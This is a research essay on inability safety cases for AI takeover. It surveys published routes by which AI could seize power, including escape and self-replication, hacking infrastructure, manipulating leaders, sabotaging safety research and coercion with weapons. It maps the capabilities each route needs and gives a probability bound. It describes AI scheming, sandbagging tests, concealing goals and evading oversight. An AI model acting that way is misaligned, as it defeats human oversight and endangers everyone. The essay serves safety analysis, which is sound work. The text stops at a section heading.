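# Inability safety cases for AI takeover: listing the routes and checking what each one requires

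## What is an inability safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write them for nuclear reactors, railways and oil platforms. An inability safety case argues that an AI system is safe because it could not cause the harm in question even if it tried. The gravest harm the argument could cover is takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity's future that humans did not choose to give and cannot take back.

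The idea dates from two 2024 papers. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the possible arguments for the safety of advanced AI into four kinds and put inability first. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) then asked what inability would mean for a system that schemes, that is, covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers have since published partial cases. One, from Google DeepMind, covers only scheming, and outside reviewers found important weaknesses in it (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026).

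### Where safety cases come from

Britain's nuclear industry was the first to have safety cases. After the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, revised in 1965, which required operators to hold a licence and produce a safety case. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found that accidents usually drove the adoption of safety cases. The explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 brought the requirement to offshore oil. On the railways, a fire at King's Cross in 1987 and a derailment at Clapham in 1988 had already changed how companies assessed risk, but privatisation and the need to manage safety across a fragmented network led to the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994.

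Aviation, which writers on AI often add to this list, belongs there only in part. The British armed forces require safety cases for military aircraft, but regulators certify civil aircraft without them, and civil aviation still has an extremely low accident rate. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit.

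A written case can also do harm if people trust it too readily. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan with 14 people aboard. Operators at its base did not know that the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, complained of "self-fulfilling prophesies", cases whose writers argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for what might make it unsafe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, reprints his list of faults as a warning to its inspectors in its guide *Safety cases*, reissued in June 2026.

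Safety cases appeal to AI researchers because the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that it has met it. Under older, prescriptive rules, the regulator laid down technical requirements for the operator to follow, and nobody has written detailed requirements for AI yet.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

ONR expects a reader to be able to trace claims through arguments to evidence. One of its sample claims is that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of radioactive products in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The argument would explain why the fuel survives each of those faults, and the evidence would consist of calculations, test results and operating experience.

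*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) expands a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. In its hypothetical case, the developer claims that it could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Claims about monitoring, revising the safety case and emergency shutdown support this. The times for these steps add up to seven days only if each step follows the last without delay, so Barrett and colleagues include that assumption as a separate claim that reviewers can see and challenge. The evidence for the shutdown claim is a successful drill, but they note that staff might not follow the protocol under pressure.

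A specific doubt like this, attached to a particular claim or step, is called a defeater. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot write working malware, and offers as evidence that it failed a test of malware writing. Someone who gets the model to produce working malware has a *rebutting* defeater, which contradicts the claim itself. Someone who finds that the test software was broken has an *undermining* defeater, which discredits the evidence. The model might also have failed a sound test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is an *undercutting* defeater, because the failure is real but does not show that the model is unable to write malware.

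*Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the method that Barrett and colleagues applied, recommends that a finished case record the defeaters its writers have answered. *Defeater Cards* (2026) further proposes that writers give their reasons in full, especially when they dismiss a defeater, so that a reviewer can check the dismissal.

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). This assumes that the components are independent, and separate lines of argument for the same claim could lower the confidence each component needs. Still, a case about takeover would have many more than seven components.

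### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case for AI as one in which the developer must show that the chance of its systems causing a catastrophe over a stated period of use is below an acceptable level. They give 0.1% as an example, but want a much lower level for total human disempowerment.

They introduce their four kinds of argument by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an *inability* argument, the robber is an infant, who could not steal it even from an unguarded room. Similarly, the AI systems could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a *control* argument, the robber is capable but in jail. The systems cannot cause a catastrophe given the monitoring and isolation that the developer imposes. In a *trustworthiness* argument, the robber is free and capable but does not steal.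 To make this argument, a developer has to show that its systems will keep behaving as intended in untested conditions. In a *deference* argument, the head of a security service vouches that the diamond is safe, just as credible AI advisors might judge other systems to be safe. Deference depends on trustworthiness, because somebody must first establish that the advisors are honest.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as systems improved. Inability arguments come first because they are practical. A red team, a group of people who look for ways to cause harm as an attacker would, lists strategies by which the system or its users could bring about a catastrophe. It then devises proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the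 strategy is for an AI system to support itself and copy itself across the internet until it has accumulated significant financial resources. The proxy task is to use a web browser to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. If the system fails even after training on demonstrations of the task, the developer has evidence of inability. That evidence can be strong when the system falls far short of the abilities a catastrophe would require, as with OpenAI's early language model GPT-2, which few people would worry could cause one.

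They nonetheless gave inability their lowest mark for scalability, meaning how far an argument stretches to more capable systems. To earn the next mark up, it would have to work for systems able to automate half of all cognitive tasks, by economic value, in at least one of the world's ten largest economies. They thought such systems could probably already earn money and replicate on the internet. The skills that make a system worth selling overlap heavily with those an inability argument needs it to lack, so the argument gets weaker as the product improves. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends this forecast to control, which also depends on capabilities staying below some level, because a red team can put an upper bound on what a system could do only while the team is more capable than the system.

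Safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) also object, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas a traditional case follows a system from early design to decommissioning. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is one small part of the argument. The objection applies most strongly to inability cases, where the main evidence is that a finished model failed some tests. Other evidence is possible in principle. Balesni and colleagues note that anyone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude that it cannot process audio, but they call the example trivial, and developers typically rely on tests.

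### Unable to scheme, or unable to do harm

Balesni and colleagues split the probability that a scheming AI causes an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(harm | will scheme)

The vertical bar means "given that". If any one factor is low, the product is low, and inability can lower it in two places.

*Scheming Inability* is the argument that P(can scheme) is low. To scheme, a system must realise that someone with opposing goals influences it through oversight. It must also conclude that it should play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change the other party's goals, and it must be able to act on that conclusion. A system that cannot reason this way will not hide its intentions, so its overseers should catch bad behaviour easily.

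*Harm Inability* is the argument that P(harm | will scheme) is low. Even if the system were scheming and nobody tried to stop it, it could not cause the harm. The argument can apply in every setting or only in a particular one. In Balesni and colleagues' example, a model with superhuman persuasion skills could not use them if its only job were to sort inputs into categories and it could not write anything else.

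If a developer could show that a model is unable to scheme, that would block every route to takeover that depends on concealment, but leave others open. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious person could train a model to sabotage infrastructure even if the model could not have devised the plan itself. A case that goes through the possible routes to takeover one by one is a Harm Inability argument. It is longer, but it allows from the start that the model may be motivated to cause harm.

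Both arguments can fail for the same system. Balesni and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario that uses invented numbers. An AI agent prepares training data for other models and can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work on its own. They expected leading developers to have such an agent by early 2026, a date that has now passed. The agent does well on tests of scheming ability, and the developer doesn't always monitor its reasoning, so the developer can't argue Scheming Inability. When told to corrupt the data so that a customer's payments go to a cryptocurrency wallet it controls, the agent succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't argue Harm Inability either and has to rely on control.

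### What a case against takeover must show

Current AI systems can do a great deal, and may lack only one or two of the capabilities that a given route to takeover requires.

Suppose a burglar wants the jewels upstairs in a house whose front door has a good lock and an alarm that rings unless someone enters a code within thirty seconds. A *route* is a sequence of events that ends with him holding the jewels, and one route goes through that door. A key and the alarm code would get him in. These are *affordances*, things that somebody gives him or leaves within his reach. If he has neither, he must be able to pick the lock and disable the alarm within thirty seconds. Those abilities are then the route's *prerequisites*, and together they make up its *capability bundle*. He fails if he lacks either one, so the householder can prove the door secure by showing that the burglar lacks one of them.

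Each prerequisite includes a level of capability. A burglar who has five minutes before the neighbours return must be able to pick the lock in that time. A *threshold* is a level that somebody sets as a trigger for action. The householder might decide to change the lock as soon as local burglars can pick that model in an hour, long before any of them can do it in five minutes. AI developers set thresholds in their safety frameworks, the policies that commit them to new safeguards or a new safety argument once a model reaches a certain level of capability.

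Affordances make a weak foundation for an inability case because they can change after the case is made. Balesni and colleagues warn that a highly autonomous AI system could acquire access or tools its deployer never meant it to have. For example, the argument that a system is harmless because it has no bank account becomes weaker as the system gets better at obtaining one.

Now suppose the householder concludes that her jewels are safe because the burglar cannot disable the alarm. She could be wrong because the alarm is off all afternoon, and he never needed to disable it. He could be better with alarms than he has let on. Or there could be an open window at the back of the house. A takeover inability case has to exclude the same three errors, so its writers must show that:

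1. the prerequisites they list for each route are necessary, with no way around them;
2. on each route, the system lacks at least one of those prerequisites;
3. no important route is missing from the list.

If all three hold, no important route is open. This inference can also be set out formally. Capability tests can help show that the system lacks a prerequisite for a listed route, but they can't show that the list includes every important route. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams "will inevitably miss threat vectors", so they don't require a complete list, only a red team that is "sufficiently competitive" with the system and its users at finding strategies. Balesni and colleagues do ask that the analysis capture every relevant capability. They recommend consulting a wide range of experts and updating the analysis as research advances, but add that there is no agreed procedure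 for making sure it is complete.

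## Which routes to AI takeover have been described, and what does each require?

There is no standard list of routes to AI takeover, though writers have produced partial ones for over twenty years. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* mentions a half-joking table of failure modes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, drew up in 2003. Most of the scenarios described since then fall under eight routes. The routes overlap, and an AI system could combine them, for example by escaping from its developer to build weapons.

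The best-known account is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thought would matter to an AI system trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification (making itself smarter), strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An ability counts as a superpower only if the system is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI system that becomes good at improving itself, takes over most of that work from them, and gains any superpowers it lacked. It prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, then acts openly.

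Inability would be easy to argue if every route required superintelligence. Kaj Sotala questioned that requirement in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a summary of his own book chapter. He argued that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the abilities needed for takeover, so a system with only those abilities would be just as worrying. He called them "crucial capabilities" and concentrated on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. How good a system must be at any of them depends on the defences it faces. According to the chapter's abstract, they could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

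### Escape and self-sustaining operation

An AI system could copy itself to computers that its developer does not control, earn money, rent more computing power and keep growing while evading shutdown. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed this route in a post on "rogue replication" and considered how such agents might grow to the equivalent of millions of people. The system would need to be able to copy its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain computing power, make money and avoid shutdown. The main affordance it would need is a connection to the internet or to cloud computing, which many deployed systems have.

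Humans could supply much of the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) said that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required for access to cloud computing. A human ally could pass them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines allies renting servers and property for AI systems. Because this "AI headquarters" would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice it. The systems could recruit these allies with threats, deception or sincere promises of good treatment later.

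AI systems might not need to escape. Sotala lists reasons why people might release a system deliberately, including competitive pressure, ethical conviction and confidence that it is safe. Karnofsky adds that a system could stay on its company's servers and only appear to be doing its job. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments.

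A small rogue deployment would have to grow enormously before it could take over. Karnofsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036 and used an existing estimate of the computing power needed to train and run it. He calculated that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. No copy would have to be smarter than a person, but the copies would have to cooperate with one another, which Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument.

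### Seizure of digital infrastructure

Bostrom sees hacking as a way to steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could infiltrate computers worldwide until they could disable or control most other people's equipment. The systems could then paralyse their opponents or force concessions from them. This route requires exceptional skill at hacking, the ability to stay hidden for a long time, and enough planning to act against many targets at once.

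*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists six conditions that must all hold for a fast AI catastrophe. One of them fails if the system has to invent a new physical technology, because it must then wait for slow real-world tests. If everything it needs is digital, it can learn what to do and use that knowledge to gain control at the speed of software.

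How much hacking the route requires depends on where the AI system is already deployed. Bengio and colleagues name three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI system has, and what permissions it holds. An AI system would not need to hack into part of an energy grid if it already ran that part or if an insider gave it access.

### Influence over leaders or the public

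Sotala describes an AI system that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, so the system is in control even though it remains confined. In one of his scenarios the company is Google, which follows its strategy AI's advice until society can no longer stop it. Meanwhile, code written by the AI sabotages other people's AI projects. This route requires good judgement, long-term planning and the ability to hide its aims, but the AI doesn't have to be especially eloquent.

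Other versions do rely on persuasion. Bostrom expected a system with superhuman skill at social manipulation to win support and steer what people do. Karnofsky mentions threats against political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AI systems. Bengio and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, along with deception and theory of mind (the ability to infer what people believe and want).

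The affordance this route requires is an audience, such as one powerful person who asks the system for advice every day, or millions of people who use it as a chatbot. A human ally with high office or a large following could supply the audience and do the persuading too.

### Interference with AI research and successor models

An AI system could bring about a takeover by another system. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who was giving his personal views, describes this possibility in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*. In his scenario, a company relies on an AI system for much of its safety research, and the system distorts that research so that the company deploys a model with harmful goals, either the system itself or a successor. Hubinger thinks most of the direct risk of takeover comes from models more intelligent than this one. But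 he expects that, in retrospect, things would have gone wrong earlier, around the time AI systems took over alignment research from people. Anthropic's risk reports treat similar interference as a pathway.

Hubinger's capability bundle has four parts:

- *planning*, which means having a good plan in the first place;
- *consistency*, which means that many copies of the model follow the plan in different situations, even if they cannot talk to one another;
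- *situational awareness*, which includes knowing when the work in hand is safety research on the model itself;
- *subterfuge*, which means acting without arousing suspicion and passing up opportunities that are too risky.

He also proposes a test for these abilities in which a model can succeed through persuasion or software engineering alone. The model might win over the people who decide whether to deploy it, or corrupt the experimental results they rely on. The developer supplies the affordances by giving the system the work. Accomplices matter less than on other routes, although a careless or sympathetic reviewer would make subterfuge easier.

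### A decisive lead through automated research

*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which sets out to build AI that can improve AI. In the summary given by *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OpenBrain's AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027. By summer, the company runs hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each far smarter than any human, and people can no longer track or control the progress. AI systems that far ahead could invent whatever else they needed.

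The system must be better at AI research than people, and must hide any harmful goals until its lead is secure. It also needs a lot of computing power and permission to use it for research, both of which an ambitious company would provide. Human researchers could make up for some of the skill the system lacks. One suggestion in the online discussion of *Superintelligence 8* is that a superb manipulator could get these researchers to do the work.

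The size of the lead depends on how quickly AI improves once it can do the research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one view in which a decade or more might pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligent AI. Progress might be this slow because work on algorithms brings diminishing returns, or because hardware and data run short. Weaker systems would then visibly change the world before stronger ones arrived, which would give people some warning.

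The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that greater intelligence would bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance. Davis replied that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. His objection weakens the analogy with human evolution, but it does not rule out that better research would produce better weapons or hacking tools.

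A system might also act before it has a decisive lead. Sotala points out that if there are several capable AI systems, each one that waits gives the others time to move first. A system might therefore attempt a takeover even with a slim chance of success if it expects its chances to get worse.

### Coercion with weapons

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a sudden loss of control in which a superintelligent AI creates biological weapons, builds drones and causes human extinction. It notes that writers on such scenarios tend not to work out the details because they focus on preventing or aligning superintelligence. The required capabilities are therefore less clearly specified than for most other routes, but they include weapons research, planning and some way to manufacture the weapons and drones.

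A system might want weapons mainly for protection. In Karnofsky's account, AI systems with their own headquarters could become dangerous enough that people hesitate to attack them, as larger countries hesitate to attack many small ones, while the systems continue to gather resources. Threats would also be useful to a system that still depended on people to run power stations and make computer chips.

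Slow physical testing would hold back even a very intelligent system that tried to invent a new weapon. Using an existing weapon demands less. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* has a category called "disaster waiting to happen", in which something capable of catastrophe is already in place and only a narrow authorisation boundary prevents its use. Sotala similarly points out that someone with the authority to use a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence. A system with that authority, or with an accomplice who had it, would not need to know how to make a weapon.

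Causing a catastrophe is easier than taking over. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as the power to do serious damage on a global scale, killing ten million or more people. Several weak AI systems, each with one crucial capability, might do that much harm before people contained them. Even if a safety case shows that a system cannot take over, the system may still be able to cause a catastrophe.

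### Helping a small group seize power

A coup that a few people stage using AI is a route to AI takeover only if the AI systems then keep the power for themselves. A commenter on the post *AI-enabled coups* thought that plotters would make this very easy for the AI, because they would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time.

People plotting a coup normally need a lot of help. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have always relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that even autocrats need the public to tolerate them. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove much of that dependence. To turn the coup into an AI takeover, the systems would have to do those jobs well and hide their intentions from the plotters. They would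 not have to escape, raise money or win over the public, because the plotters would bring money, authority and access.

Some people might want AI systems to end up in charge. Bengio and colleagues mention people who believe that less human control over AI would be good, and people who might try to remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons as they become more emotionally attached to them. They add that nobody knows how common these motives are.

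### Gradual transfer of power without any seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose power permanently without any AI system seizing it. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but more importantly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI does the work instead, people lose wages, and with them the spending that leads companies to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation.

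In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, they cannot afford basic necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials.

The AI systems need only be better or cheaper than people at most jobs. They do not have to deceive anyone, break into anything or coordinate with one another, and no single system has to do everything. Employers, consumers and governments supply the affordances as they hand over one task after another. This can still be a takeover, even if each handover is voluntary, because nobody chooses the overall result. The overlap between saleable and dangerous skills weakens inability arguments in general, and on this route the overlap is complete.

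Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop making matters worse. Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening, organise against it and change its course. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that those who resist will lose to competitors who do not. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but Jedlička's historical comparisons are meant only as illustrations and do not show that resistance would succeed.

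Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), which predates both papers, included gradual handover among four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage. Sotala noted that the four can combine. For example, a system that had gradually acquired a great deal of power could still find a way to become much more powerful all at once.

### How the lists compare

Bostrom, Karnofsky, and Bengio and colleagues all describe AI systems that could hide what they are doing while people can still stop them. Bostrom's system then takes over because it is more capable than civilisation, whereas Karnofsky's systems take over because there are so many of them. Sotala allows for either and adds systems that take over because people have put them in a position of power. The route that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires neither concealment nor an attack.

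Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities, rather than routes, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: agentic capabilities (acting and planning independently), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. This list overlaps with Bostrom's mainly in planning and persuasion. Most of Bostrom's other superpowers are ways to gain power, such as hacking and making money, while most of the other items in the 2026 list help a system avoid detection or shutdown. A route might need both kinds. Bengio and colleagues say that their list is not exhaustive and that experts disagree about which capabilities, in what combination and at what level, would be enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses broader conditions: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence.

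Each list also leaves something out. Bengio and colleagues restrict their discussion of loss of control to "active" scenarios and cover some of the passive ones elsewhere. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, exclude human disempowerment from their survey of loss-of-control scenarios because it is too uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues set aside sudden seizures of power. Hubinger's route through safety research has no counterpart among Bostrom's superpowers, and its closest match in Sotala's scenarios is the strategy AI that sabotages rival projects. A developer who used only one list would miss routes that the others include, and even the combined lists may be incomplete.

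### Which capabilities recur

In the table, "needed" means the route depends on the capability unless people supply the same thing. "Option" means the capability is one of several ways to complete part of the route. The entries are approximate because few of these writers say how strong a capability must be.

| Route | Planning | Concealment | Persuasion | Hacking | Research and engineering | Ordinary paid work |
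|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape and self-sustaining operation | needed | needed | option | option | – | needed |
| Seizure of digital infrastructure | needed | needed | option | needed | – | – |
| Influence over leaders or the public | needed | needed | option | – | – | option |
| Interference with AI research | needed | needed | option | – | option | – |
| Decisive lead through automated research | needed | needed | option | – | needed | – |
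| Coercion with weapons | needed | needed | option | option | option | – |
| Helping a small group seize power | needed | needed | – | – | – | needed |
| Gradual transfer of power | – | – | – | – | – | needed |

Every route except the last requires both planning and concealment, so evidence that a system lacked either one would count against seven routes. Six routes can involve persuasion, but none of them requires it. An AI system that is bad at persuasion could instead gain influence by giving reliable advice, use its software engineering skills to interfere with research, or work for plotters who do not need persuading.

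An AI system that is weak at hacking still has other options. Its developer might release it, an insider might give it access, or a company might put it in charge of the system it would otherwise have had to break into. It might also get better at hacking. Bostrom observed that a system with strong skills in AI research could use them to build the skills it lacked.

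## How does the argument get from missing capabilities to no working route?

An AI system that cannot persuade anyone might still be able to take over by hacking. Takeover needs only one working route, so an inability case has to rule out all of them. But a route works only if the system has every capability the route requires, so showing that one is missing is enough to rule it out.

One missing capability can rule out several routes. A *blocking set* is a set of capabilities that contains at least one prerequisite of each listed route. If the system lacks everything in the set, no listed route works. The developer can then concede that the system has many dangerous capabilities outside the set.

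Seven of the eight routes to takeover require planning, so an AI system that could not plan could not follow them. The eighth, gradual transfer of power, requires only ordinary paid work. An inability argument covering all eight routes would therefore have to show that AI systems cannot do paid work, which they already can. Since an inability argument cannot rule out this route, a safety case must either declare it out of scope or address it with a different kind of argument.

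### From doubts about capabilities to a bound on risk

Evaluators can rarely be certain that a system lacks a capability. They can usually only estimate the probability that the system has it at the level a route requires. If two routes require the same capability at different levels, the case has to use the lower level.

These probabilities put a ceiling on the probability of takeover, in four steps:

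1. Suppose a listed route works. Then the system has all of that route's prerequisites.
2. At least one of those prerequisites is in the blocking set, so the system has at least one capability in the blocking set.
3. The probability that some listed route works is therefore no higher than the probability that at least one capability in the blocking set is present. That, in turn, is no higher than the sum of their separate probabilities, because adding them up counts any overlap more than once.
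4. The system might also take over by a route that nobody listed. Call the probability of this *u* and add it.

The result is:

P(takeover) ≤ sum of P(capability is present), over the blocking set, + u

The term u also has to cover any way around a supposed prerequisite, since that amounts to another unlisted route.

The bound holds whether or not the capabilities are independent, which matters because a better model usually improves at many things at once. Clymer and colleagues give rules for combining the probabilities in a safety case exactly, but they require conditional probabilities. An evaluator would have to estimate, for example, how likely a system is to be a skilled hacker given that it is highly autonomous. Using the blocking set avoids these estimates but gives a less precise result.

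### A worked example

Consider an invented system and an invented list of four routes, which require:

- autonomy and cyber skill;
- autonomy and persuasion;
- stealth and research skill;
- persuasion and planning.

After testing the system, evaluators put the probability that each capability is present at 0.05 for autonomy, 0.6 for cyber skill, 0.1 for persuasion, 0.02 for stealth, 0.5 for research skill and 0.4 for planning. Six blocking sets are minimal, meaning that none would still block every route if a capability were dropped from the set. The table gives the bound from each set, omitting u, for this system and for a later version whose probability of autonomy has risen to 0.9.

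| Blocking set | Autonomy at 0.05 | Autonomy at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| autonomy, persuasion, stealth | **0.17** | 1.02 |
| autonomy, planning, stealth | 0.47 | 1.32 |
| autonomy, persuasion, research skill | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| cyber skill, persuasion, stealth | 0.72 | **0.72** |
| autonomy, planning, research skill | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| cyber skill, persuasion, research skill | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Every set gives a valid bound, so the developer can use the lowest. For the original system, the lowest is 0.17, from the set of autonomy, persuasion and stealth. The system is probably good at hacking, but every listed route that uses hacking also requires autonomy.

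Once autonomy is probably present, the old blocking set gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The best remaining set replaces autonomy with cyber skill and gives a bound of 0.72. If u is 0.05, the totals are 0.22 for the original system and 0.77 for the later one.

The case now depends on the system's cyber skill, although that skill did not change between the two versions. If further testing lowered the probability that the system has cyber skill from 0.6 to 0.1, the total would fall from 0.77 to 0.27. Further tests of planning would not lower the total, because the system's lack of persuasion skill already closes the route that requires planning. A developer could use this calculation to decide which tests to run next.

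### Upper bounds, not estimates

The bound of 0.17 is an upper limit on the chance that the system has every capability needed for at least one listed route. If the six capabilities were independent, that chance would be about 8%. It would reach 17% only in the extreme case where autonomy, persuasion and stealth never occurred together but each always came with the other skill its route required. Even a system with every capability for a route might never attempt a takeover, or might try and fail, so 0.17 is not the chance of takeover through a listed route. For the same reasons, a total of 0.77 means that the case has failed to rule out takeover, not that takeover is likely.

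The sum can also count the same doubt several times. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system sandbagged on every test and has all the capabilities in a blocking set of three. The sum counts that 10% once for each capability, which adds 0.3 to the bound. Evaluators can instead count the 10% once and then add, for each capability, the probability that it is present even though the system did not sandbag.

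A useful bound has to be very low. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. If that 0.1% were split equally among three capabilities and u, each could have a probability of at most 0.025%, or one in 4,000. Tests are unlikely to justify that much confidence unless the system falls far short of the level required.

A score that predicts bad behaviour well may still not set an upper limit on the risk. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores. It compared the results with the models' behaviour in 400 simulated cases, where a model failed if it completed a harmful task without a monitoring model noticing. The correlation between score and failure rate was 0.84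 across models, but 0.57 for particular models in particular scenarios.

Multiplying the factors makes the score zero if any factor is zero. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* objects that multiplying needs a separate justification for each route, because a factor may be essential to one route and irrelevant to another. Gradual transfer of power, for instance, does not require a system to evade monitoring. Huang and colleagues' overall score also averages different harmful capabilities, so a model that was excellent at hacking and poor at everything else would get a middling capability score, even if hacking alone were enough for some route. When they score a specific scenario, they use only the capabilities relevant to it, which is closer to checking one route at a time.

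### When one capability makes up for another

So far we have treated each capability as either present or absent, but real skills come in degrees, and a system may be able to make up for weakness in one with strength in another. For example, a hacker who is good at tricking employees into revealing their passwords needs less technical skill.

Suppose a developer scores models on hacking and persuasion from 0 to 1 and sets a threshold of 0.8 for each, and that a route works whenever the two scores add up to at least 1.4. A model that scores 0.75 on both is below both thresholds, so the developer concludes that it lacks both capabilities. But its scores add up to 1.5, so the route works.

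The developer wrongly treated a score of 0.8 as a prerequisite of this route, so showing that both scores are below 0.8 does not rule it out. The route requires at least 0.4 on each skill, since even a perfect score on the other adds only 1 to the total. It also requires at least 0.7 on one of them. The developer could therefore rule out the route by showing that either score is below 0.4, or that both are below 0.7.

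In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues found that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually account for this problem, which they describe as the risk from "capability A at x% + capability B at y%". They also found no consensus on how to assess it. Researchers disagree about what some of the capabilities consist of, including whether a system must be able to copy itself before autonomous replication becomes dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers an equation in which pairs of factors can reinforce each other, but it is only an illustration and its coefficients are not based on data. So nobody knows what number should replace 1.4 outside invented examples.

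### Tools and human helpers

New tools can raise a model's effective ability after testing. Clymer and colleagues point out that better scaffolding (the software and prompting techniques built around a model) has greatly improved what models can do. They doubt that a red team would find the best scaffolding for any given task. A model that scores 0.75 in a test might therefore score above 0.8 with tools that someone builds a month later.

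A human helper can supply a prerequisite that the system lacks. In the worked example, suppose a skilled hacker helps the original system. The route through autonomy and cyber skill then requires only autonomy, which was already in the best blocking set, so the bound stays at 0.17. If the helper is instead good at hiding the system's activities, the route through stealth and research skill requires only research skill. Research skill then has to replace stealth in the blocking set, and the bound rises to 0.65. A case is safer if it relies on the system lacking capabilities that people would find hard to supply.

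Even a precise-looking threshold may not specify who is working with the model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that companies often fail to say whether a threshold refers to the model alone or to the model used by a particular kind of person. A model that cannot help a novice attack a well-defended target might still help an expert do so, and tests without experts could underestimate the risk. The paper is mainly about people misusing AI, but the same omission would matter if the AI had the plan and an expert were helping it.

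A system cut off from its tools can still get help from people, who can act on what it writes. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that set their own objectives and hire people only for narrow specialist jobs or physical work. Someone doing one of these jobs might not know what it was for.

### Many copies of one model

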